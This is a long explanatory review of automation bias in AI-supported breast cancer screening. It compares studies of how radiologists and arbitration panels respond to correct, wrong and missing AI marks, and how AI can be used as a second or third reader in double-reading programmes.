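Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the original trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They scored each reader's unaided skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it unaided. For the 44 weaker readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six strongest readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (interval 3.4 to 25.7), from 40% to about 26%. The software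 had correctly marked only four of those 15 cancers.

The strongest readers' loss amounts to about 13 of 89 decisions, and the researchers set the boundaries between the groups after seeing the results. Some of the six may also have ranked among the strongest because they were lucky in the unaided readings, and would have done worse the next time anyway. The weaker readers caught 29% of the hardest cancers unaided, so if the strongest readers' whole advantage was luck, luck would explain 11 of the 14.5 points lost. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that luck mattered much, because a reader's skill score was not significantly related to sensitivity. They also found no significant effect when they looked separately at the cancers that the software had marked wrongly, which counts against the idea that wrong output caused the loss.

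### Planted errors

In the 2023 experiment *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

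| Radiologists | Number | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

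These figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, so the drop includes the help radiologists got from the right ones, though people often read it as the damage done by the wrong ones alone. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points, not 37. A wrong rating also doesn't always change what happens to the woman, since two neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the experiment measured responses to simulated advice, so its figures don't apply directly to a working clinic.

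Experience gave readers some protection in Dratsch's study, whereas in the British trial the strongest readers' performance seemed to drop most. The two results are compatible. When the software leaves a hard cancer unmarked, a strong reader may miss a cancer they would otherwise have found, while a weak reader would probably have missed it anyway. The wrong suggestions in Dratsch's study could mislead anyone capable of rating the mammogram correctly.

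### Real AI errors, with eye tracking

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real mistakes made by a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the AI and then again with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

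| Measure | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity when the AI missed the cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity when the AI raised a false alarm | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second when the AI missed the cancer | 0.47 | 0.44 |

With 14 cases in each group, the median reader caught 10 of the cancers without the AI and five or six with it. This is the cleanest of the experiments in one respect, because the same people read the same mammograms with and without real AI output.

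The study's main weakness is its fixed order. Everyone read unaided first, so any change over the six weeks could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. The readers may have learned from the first round that the set contained many unusual cases, or remembered some of them. The results on false alarms add to this concern. With the AI, readers recalled fewer of the women whose cancers it had missed and fewer of the healthy women it had marked. A general shift towards recalling fewer women would produce both results.

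The AI's scores may offer another explanation for how readers responded to its false alarms. The AI marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 and showed the score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces the images of a healthy woman whom six of the ten readers would have recalled without the AI and only two with it. The AI had marked her images three times, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. A reader who was already worried about one of those areas could easily have taken a low score as a sign that it was probably harmless. If so, the readers were following the AI's scores rather than resisting its false alarms.

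The eye tracking also doesn't establish why readers missed cancers. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. But the drop in fixations is small, from about 14 to 13 over a 30-second reading, and hardly seems enough to explain the loss of nearly half of the cancers that the readers had caught. Alberdi and colleagues had suggested a second mechanism, in which the reader sees something doubtful, notices that the software hasn't marked it, and decides it is harmless. The small change in eye movements fits that better, although an average over the whole image can't show whether readers looked at the cancer itself.

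All these test sets contained far more computer errors than would occur in a screening programme, so they exaggerate the overall harm from wrong output. They may not exaggerate the effect of a single error, because a reader who meets an error every few cases has more chance to become suspicious than one who has seen the software be right for months.

### Why a missing mark is hard to resist

A reader can check a false mark quickly by looking at the marked spot and deciding whether it is suspicious. To check for a missing mark, the reader has to search all four images again, as they would without the computer, because nothing shows them where to look.

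Trusting a blank image is also reasonable most of the time. Suppose 8 of 1,000 women have cancer, and the software marks something on 90% of the women with cancer and 75% of the healthy ones, roughly as the older CAD systems did. Among women with marks, 9.6 per 1,000 have cancer, hardly more than the original 8. Among women without marks, 3.2 per 1,000 do. The absence of marks therefore changes the probability of cancer more than their presence does, even though the designers intended the marks to be the signal. Readers who relax over a blank image are nearly always right, so relaxing becomes a habit.

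In the original British trial, Alberdi and colleagues found signs of this habit. When readers had been unsure about a healthy woman, they tended to move towards clearing her once they had the software. This is a benefit, but the same behaviour leads readers to miss cancers that the software did not mark.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. Four radiologists read mammograms as second readers and could see the areas that a first reader, either a person or an AI, had marked. They removed 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed (38%). Some of those cancers were probably hard for anyone to see, so the missing marks don't explain all of the second readers' misses.

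False marks can still do harm. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than more experienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high. In screening, that would lead to unnecessary recalls.

### When both readers see the same output

If two readers both look less carefully at images the AI has left unmarked, they will miss the same cancers. The table shows the consequences for 1,000 cancers, of which the AI marks 900 and misses 100. For the 100, it uses the miss rates from Taib's experiment, 29% unaided and 61% with the AI. For the 900, it assumes that a correct mark lowers a reader's miss rate from 20% to 15%. It also assumes that the programme recalls every woman whom either reader picks, and that the two readers' misses are unrelated within each group.

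| Who reads | Misses among the 900 | Misses among the 100 | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, no AI | 180 | 29 | 209 |
| One reader who sees the AI's marks | 135 | 61 | 196 |
| Two readers, no AI | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| Two readers, one of whom sees the marks | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| Two readers who both see the marks | 20 | 37 | 57 |

The same marks that help a reader working alone make a pair perform worse. A pair already catches most of the cancers that one reader would overlook, so correct marks add less, and when the AI misses a cancer, the pair loses its second chance to find it. Hard cases would raise every pair's total misses, for the reasons behind the joint-miss formula.

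As with the nurses who copied software, a more accurate AI can make up for the cancers that both readers miss because the AI did. If the AI missed 50 of the 1,000 cancers instead of 100, two readers who both saw its marks would miss 40, compared with 42 without the AI. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, radiologists who could see the marks found more cancers.

A simulation based on 149,105 screening visits in the Australian state of Victoria shows the same difference between one reader and two. In the records, an average radiologist caught 66.3% of cancers, and two radiologists with an arbitrator caught 79.8%. The AI alone would have caught 75.0%, and specificity was close to 96% for all three. If readers always followed the AI, any arrangement would perform like the AI alone, so sensitivity would rise by nearly nine percentage points for a single radiologist and fall by nearly five for the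 pair.

The simulation also covered less extreme scenarios, in which readers deferred to the AI in up to half of their disagreements with it. In one pathway, the AI decided the clearest cases alone and radiologists read the rest. This pathway caught 81.7% of cancers when the radiologists could not see the AI's answer. When they could see it, sensitivity fell towards 75% as they followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers chose how often readers deferred, so the simulation shows how automation bias would affect a reader working with AI, but not how strong that bias is in practice.

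One experiment has tested real pairs of readers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 Swedish mammograms, half from women with cancer. Two of them read each mammogram without seeing each other's opinion, and two discussed it if either reader had flagged it. They did this first without AI, then again six weeks later with the AI's marks and scores visible to everyone.

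| Measure | Pairs without AI | Pairs with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that neither reader flagged, of 379 | 61 | 84 |
| Sensitivity after discussion | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity after discussion | 67% | 86% |
| Average reading time | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |

After discussion, the pairs using the AI missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, so their total misses rose from 61 to 84. This is the kind of joint failure that the arithmetic predicts, but the comparison can't separate how much of the rise came from more overlap between the readers' misses and how much came from each reader missing more cancers. As in Taib's experiment, the order was fixed, and with three radiologists, one person's habits could affect the result.

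It is also unclear whether the pairs did worse overall. Half the women in the set had cancer, and the radiologists recalled women far more readily than they would in practice. The AI, set by its users for ordinary screening, led them to recall fewer. A real screening programme could not keep recalling a third of healthy women, so the people running it might accept a six-point loss in sensitivity to cut that share to 14%.

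Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025), in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, reached a more favourable result. They had radiologists read with and without AI, then simulated double reading. AI support raised sensitivity in every arrangement and helped the weaker radiologists most. So shared output does not always harm a pair's performance, and the effect probably depends on the software, its threshold and the mix of cases.

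### Deciding before seeing the output

Pesapane's own experiment gives little support for having readers decide before they see the computer's output, though in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* he calls this the cheapest available protection against anchoring.

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues describe that experiment in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the software. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the results for these altered cases.

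| When the AI's rating appeared | Radiologists misled, AI alone | Radiologists misled, AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist decided | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Deciding first lowered the rate by two points. A rough interval for the difference runs from 12 points lower to 8 points higher, so a moderate benefit is still possible. But the second row counts only radiologists who abandoned a correct first answer. Radiologists reading unaided were right in about 86% of cases. If the first answers of those who decided first were equally accurate, they abandoned nearly 40% of their correct answers.

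Readers who make a first decision before seeing the computer's findings search the whole image without being influenced by them, but the computer can still affect their conclusion if they are allowed to change it. Alberdi's readers also had instructions to look at the films before the marks, but nobody recorded what they thought at that point. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees recorded a rating and then reassessed it with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI highlighted something they had overlooked, which is what a hospital wants from a second look. Others changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

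Programmes could enforce CAD's original rule, that marks can add a recall but never cancel one. Software could do this by locking the first recall, but none of these experiments tried it. Individual readers in the Swedish pairs withdrew 168 flags in the session with AI, 57 for women with cancer and 111 for healthy women. In real screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, nearly all the withdrawn flags would be false alarms, and a programme that locked them in would need arbitrators to clear them.

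Heatmaps helped much more than deciding first, roughly halving the radiologists' error rate. This result may not hold outside the experiment. The researchers altered the software's rating, but if the heatmap still came from the original analysis, it would have contradicted the altered rating and revealed the error. When software makes a real mistake, the heatmap reflects the same mistake. Pesapane himself warns that such a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing. The radiologists were also seeing the mammograms for the third time.

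Some evidence also supports telling readers where an opinion came from. Sossavi and colleagues randomly varied whether second readers were told if the first reader was a person or an AI. Telling them raised the rate at which they corrected errors from 13.6% to 19.1%. They were also better at correcting the AI's errors than a colleague's, which counts against the idea that people always defer to machines. However, most of these corrections removed false alarms. Second readers also dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all marked by the AI. They knew the source in seven of those cases and didn't in the other six, so knowing it did not protect against too much distrust.

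### Remedies without a test

Other proposals have less evidence behind them. Dratsch suggested to RSNA that systems could display a confidence level, that hospitals could teach radiologists how the software reaches its results, and that making people feel accountable for their decisions might help. Pesapane proposes that radiologists log every disagreement with the AI so that after a year they can see where it fails in their own department. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, because an update to the software or the X-ray machine can change the AI's accuracy without anyone noticing.

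The timing of the output will get a better test. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, compared reading with and without AI. RSNA reports that the team is now studying whether the output should appear as soon as a case opens or only when the radiologist asks for it. They are also trying to predict when the AI's output is uncertain, so that the system could show it only when it is likely to help. Radiologists would then have to learn that a lack of output can mean uncertainty as well as a clear image.

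Taib and colleagues want manufacturers to set their thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. They also want the number of marks not to rise, because readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. But for any given system, a lower threshold means more marks. It also makes the absence of marks stronger evidence that a woman does not have cancer. In the earlier example, if the software marked 98% of women with cancer and 90% of healthy women, only 1.6 per 1,000 women without marks would have cancer, half the previous rate. Fewer women would have an unmarked cancer, but the readers of their images would have even more reason to trust the absence of marks.

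## AI as a separate reader, with people settling disagreements

A screening programme can run the AI as a separate reader, hide its output from the radiologist, and ask people to settle the cases where the two disagree. The first readings are then an independent double check. But the people who arbitrate usually know whether the AI or the radiologist flagged the mammogram, so they can still give the AI's opinion too much weight or too little.

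### Three separate readers in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists and a commercial AI system independently read every mammogram. The trial covered 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. If any of the three readers flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. During the discussion, they could see the AI's score for the whole examination, and an outline and score for each suspicious area.

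Every woman had all three readings, so the researchers could work out the result for different combinations of readers.

| Measure | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 73 fewer women. The 95% interval runs from no difference to 9% more cancers, so it hardly matters here that the trial's non-inferiority margin was loose. That margin would have allowed for finding 15% fewer cancers, or about 37.

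The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had cleared, and it marked the right place in all 19. It missed 23 that at least one radiologist had flagged. Only recalled women had further tests, so nobody knows how many cancers all three readers missed, and the trial can't provide a conditional miss rate.

The four columns only approximate four real programmes, because they all rely on the same panel discussions. When only the AI had flagged a woman, the panel knew that two radiologists had cleared her, whereas in a programme with one radiologist and AI, only one would have. Dembrower and colleagues think this knowledge made the panel more likely to clear her. If so, the trial underestimates what the AI could add. The panel could also see the AI's scores when discussing a radiologist's flag, which is not possible in ordinary double reading.

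### Whose flags the panel acted on

In 2025 Dembrower's team published an analysis of 54,991 women from the trial, grouped by which readers had flagged the mammogram. The table combines figures from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The approximate counts are calculated from the published percentages.

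| Flagged by | Mammograms | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 9 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 19 |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 9 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 38.6% | 25% | about 61 |
| All three | about 480 | 82.6% | 34.2% | about 135 |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as one flagged only by the AI. But among the women it recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the AI.

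The panel also seems to have given little weight to the AI's decisions to clear women. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram that the AI had cleared, the panel recalled 360 women, nine of whom had cancer. When one radiologist and the AI flagged a mammogram, the panel recalled 244 women, about 61 of whom had cancer. Women whom the AI had cleared made up nearly half of all recalls (623 of 1,348) and had 18 of the roughly 233 cancers. Cancelling all those recalls would have spared about 600 women a false alarm, but the programme would have missed the 18 cancers, about 16 of them invasive.

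The researchers concluded that radiologists relied less on the AI than on each other. An accompanying editorial by Grimm (2025) is titled *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*.

The high yield from AI flags doesn't prove mistrust, however. Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 mammograms that only the AI has flagged. Ten show a cancer that anyone can see once the AI has pointed to it, and the rest look normal. The panel recalls those ten women and 35 others, so it recalls 4.5% and finds cancer in 22% of those recalled. These are almost exactly the Stockholm figures, but this panel has made no mistake, and recalling more women would find no more cancers. Whether a panel should recall more women depends on how many of those it dismissed had cancer, which the yield doesn't measure.

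In Stockholm, the panel dismissed 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers planned to count the interval cancers among these women after a longer follow-up. They also acknowledged that the AI may have picked up signs less obvious to radiologists, which would explain the low recall rate even if the panel did not mistrust the AI.

### Cancers that London arbitrators dismissed

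*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used data from two London screening centres, with follow-up long enough to count the cancers that arbitration panels dismissed. The study began with past mammograms from 50,000 women and kept 45,602 that had usable records and that Google's AI system could process. It compared the original two readers with a pair made up of the first reader and the AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's own rules. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, and the other arbitrates every case that either reader flags.

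The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screen, three years later. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| When the cancer came to light | Total | Flagged by two people | Kept after arbitration | Flagged by one person or AI | Kept after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
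| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

After arbitration, the AI arrangement was non-inferior to two human readers, using the study's margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Its sensitivity was 1.2 points higher (interval 0.7 lower to 3.2 higher) and its specificity was 0.3 points higher. Sensitivity was only about 49% because half of the cancers were found after the original screen, and many of these were probably hard or impossible to see at the time.

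The AI arrangement flagged 70 more cancers than two people did before arbitration, but only nine more after it. The panels kept 41% of the later cancers that two people had flagged (21 of 51), but only 25% of those that one person or the AI had flagged (31 of 124).

Studies that stop before arbitration may overstate how many more cancers are found with AI. In a companion study of five English screening services, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) estimated that replacing one reader with AI would increase the number of cancers flagged by about 18% to 20%. The increase in London was similar before arbitration, at 17%, but fell to under 3% afterwards.

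In 93 cases, the panel overruled an AI flag on a woman who had cancer. Thirteen of these cancers had come to light at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 came to light at the next screen. The AI had not always found the cancer itself. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the cases:

- In 24, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer and at least one other place.
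- In four, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had marked only one correctly.
- In 36, it had marked only the wrong places.

The arbitrators' decisions affected no one's care, so the study can't show how many of the 93 cancers recalling the women would have revealed. Further tests might have found nothing in a woman whose cancer appeared three years later. When two people had done the first readings, the study's arbitrators also dismissed 26 cancers that the original programme had found.

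Using AI as the second reader also shifts work to the arbitrators. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, as Warren and colleagues assumed, the time saved at the two centres is 33% and 34%, before allowing for the 8.7% of mammograms that the AI couldn't process and two people would still have to read. Warren and colleagues reported savings of 36% and 44% because they left the original arbitrations out of the total time. Kelly and colleagues, who included both those arbitrations and the unprocessed mammograms, calculated a saving of 32%.

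### AI as a third reader in Germany and Hungary

A programme can also keep both radiologists and add the AI as a third reader. This takes extra time, but the AI can then only add to the cases that people review.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tried this at a German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, two readers and a programme director discussed the case with the AI's result available.

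Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe a different procedure at four Hungarian sites. The AI's flag was used only if ordinary double reading had ended without a recall. An extra arbitrator then looked at the areas the AI had marked. In the pilot, three arbitrators reviewed each flagged case before one of them decided, but in routine use one arbitrator reviewed it alone.

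The table shows, for each country, what the AI added to the readings of two radiologists. The Hungarian figures combine the extended pilot and the first seven months of routine use.

| Measure | Sweden | Germany | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 55,581 | 15,356 | 25,065 |
| Extra cases for people to review | 1,898 | 861 | 2,210 |
| Extra recalls | 87 | 149 | 70 |
| Extra cancers found | 19 | 10 | 24 |
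| Share of AI-only flags recalled | 4.6% | 17.3% | 3.2% |
| Cancer among the extra recalls | 22% | 7% | 34% |
| Cancers found per 100 AI-only flags | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The German programme made about 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer it found, the Swedish programme five and the Hungarian programme three. Yet all three found about one cancer for every 100 mammograms that only the AI had flagged. The German panel recalled about four times the share of these women that the Swedish panel did, but found hardly any more cancers.

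This suggests that the Swedish panel would not have found many more cancers by recalling more women, at least with the usual follow-up tests. The comparison is rough, because the three programmes used different software and thresholds, and ten German cancers are too few to rule out a rate nearly twice as high.

The two Hungarian phases show a similar pattern. Arbitrators recalled 2.1% of the AI-flagged women in the extended pilot and 4.0% in routine use. The share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 59% to 23%, and the number of cancers found per 100 flags fell slightly. The sites also changed the AI's threshold between the two phases, so the arbitrators' decisions were not the only difference.

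It is also unclear how much the extra cancers matter. Nine of the ten in Germany were invasive, but all nine had features typical of slow-growing tumours, and Lehnen and colleagues raise the possibility of overdiagnosis. In Stockholm, eight of the 19 were DCIS. The AI in the German study also missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to be cautious about replacing a radiologist based on the total number of cancers found.

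A fall in interval cancers would suggest that the extra cancers mattered, but neither the German nor the Hungarian study followed women long enough to detect such a fall.

### Why arbitrators might be right to be sceptical

Most AI flags that radiologists disagree with are false alarms. The London panels overruled the AI's flags on 2,400 women, only 93 (3.9%) of whom had a cancer diagnosed within 39 months. Recalling all these women would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, which no screening programme is likely to accept.

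Some of the cancers may also have been invisible to people. A panel that sees normal tissue in the marked area has little reason to act, and the AI may have marked the wrong place. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* describes a study in which the software located fewer of the interval cancers with no signs on the earlier mammogram than of those with at least minimal signs. If the AI flags a woman who has cancer but marks the wrong area, a biopsy of that area will not find the cancer.

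For some women, the arbitrators also had earlier mammograms, which the London AI did not analyse. These were available for about three-quarters of the women with overruled cancers, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arrangement. An area that hasn't changed in three years is less likely to be cancer, so the arbitrators had a good reason to clear some of these women, even though those decisions turned out to be wrong.

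Scepticism is therefore reasonable as a general rule, but it doesn't explain everything the panels did. In Stockholm, they recalled hundreds of women because one or two colleagues had flagged them, and about 3% of those women had cancer. An overruled AI flag can also indicate a higher risk. In London, the women whose AI flags the panels overruled had nearly six times the cancer risk of the other women who would not have been recalled, about 0.7% of whom had cancer within 39 months. A panel that can choose only between recall and the next routine screen has no way to act on that higher risk.

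There are intermediate options. The researchers in AuntMinnieEurope's report suggest that a high AI score without visible signs could lead to supplemental screening. Warren and colleagues mention additional imaging or earlier follow-up for some women, and sending the AI's most confident flags to recall without arbitration. None of the studies above tested these ideas. Extra imaging would also cause false alarms of its own and might add to overdiagnosis.

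### What the arbitrators see

The London arbitrators first looked at the current and earlier mammograms. They then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's marks together. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but gave no scores, so a box that barely passed the threshold looked the same as one the AI rated very suspicious.

False boxes may have made the correct ones less convincing. The overruled cancer cases had an average of 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for healthy women. That is nearly as many as older CAD software produced in a British study, which found about 1.6 false marks per case.

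Few of the arbitrators had much trust in the AI. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" it, one did not trust it at all, and five chose a higher rating. Twelve thought it flagged too many specks of calcium, and twelve thought it was unreliable when earlier images were available. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's account of the work, calls for research on building experts' trust and on making the AI's results easier to explain. But trust alone would also lead arbitrators to accept more of the 2,307 false alarms, so they need a way to tell correct flags from false ones.

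Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box and the type of abnormality, having the AI compare earlier mammograms, and telling arbitrators afterwards which women had cancer. Confidence values alone are unlikely to be enough, because the Stockholm panel could see scores and still recalled only 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged.

Fewer false flags would probably help, and the Hungarian data suggest that a programme can reduce them while missing few of the additional cancers. Ng and colleagues calculated the effect of a stricter threshold across the extended pilot and routine use. The AI would have sent 731 cases to the extra arbitrators instead of 2,210, and they would still have found 21 of the 24 additional cancers. One case in 35 would have led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 92, which would give arbitrators more reason to look closely at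 each flag. The calculation assumes that arbitrators would have made the same decisions about the remaining cases.

Programmes could also change what arbitrators know about the source of a flag. In Stockholm, arbitrators knew when only the AI had flagged a woman and two colleagues had cleared her. In Hungary, they reviewed only such cases. A panel could instead see the marked area without being told who had marked it, and give its opinion before learning who had agreed.

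No one in these studies tried this, and it might not help. In Sossavi's experiment, second readers corrected more errors when they knew whether a person or an AI had read first. But researchers could use the same method to test whether panels mistrust the AI, by showing them identical marks attributed at random to a colleague or to the AI. If panels recalled patients equally often in both cases, the low recall rate in Stockholm would reflect the findings the AI flagged rather than mistrust of the AI.

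Eric Topol, a physician, and Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, want AI and radiologists to have clearly separate roles. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar says "we're stuck between distrust and dependence". Separate first readings deal with the dependence but not the distrust, because someone still has to decide what to do when the AI flags a woman a radiologist would clear.

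## AI output shown to the radiologists in national screening

In MASAI, the large Swedish trial, radiologists saw the AI's output before they decided, so the two checks were not separate. Only one radiologist read most of the mammograms. The programme still found more cancers than two radiologists without AI, with 44% fewer readings. A shared answer therefore does not always ruin a double check.

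### One reader or two, depending on the score

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the mammogram and whether they could see marks on suspicious areas. The table shows this arrangement and the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, as reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*.

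| Risk score | Radiologists | AI marks | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | Yes, for both | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The software failed to score the other 306 mammograms, which had ordinary double reading.

Radiologists in the AI group knew the software's score for every mammogram before they opened it. They first read the images without the software's marks, then switched the marks on if there were any. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and the radiologists had instructions to recall the women in these cases unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

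When the AI gave a score of 10, the second radiologist saw both the first radiologist's decision and the AI's output, so the check was primed and shared. Second readers in the control group also saw the first reader's opinion, as is normal practice in the region. MASAI therefore compared AI support with a primed double check, not an independent one.

### More cancers found and no more interval cancers

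The first six rows below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three come from the final report on the same 105,915 women, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

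| Measure | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Positive predictive value | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
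| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 (interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 falls just within that margin. The result does not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, quotes Gommers and her co-authors acknowledging that the trial was too small to show superiority.

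The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (P = 0.031), but it is less impressive than it looks because every extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even a harmless one. If the AI group had found the same 338 cancers but had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. Most of the 6.7-point gain therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found, and only about two points come from fewer interval cancers.

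Whether those 76 extra cancers mattered is still uncertain. Twenty-three were in situ, nearly all of them DCIS, and 53 were invasive. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade DCIS, which carries the greatest risk of overdiagnosis, and screening with AI support found 16 triple-negative cancers, compared with 6 without it. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were the lowest grade. The next screening round should help to resolve this, because if AI support found these cancers early, fewer should turn up in the AI-supported group.

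### Why sharing the output did so little damage

In the earlier calculation, two readers who both saw an AI's marks did worse than two who didn't, because both tended to miss whatever the AI had missed. MASAI mostly avoided this by using two readers only for exams the AI had flagged. A misplaced mark could still mislead both radiologists, but a low risk score could not.

The cancers that the AI underrated were mostly among the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, which one human reader checked instead of two. Dropping the second reader probably led to few missed cancers. Among the first 39,996 women, single readers found 36 cancers in this score range. If a second reader would have found 13% more, as in Coolen's Dutch study, the programme missed about five cancers by using only one, while screening with AI support as a whole found 41 more than the control group.

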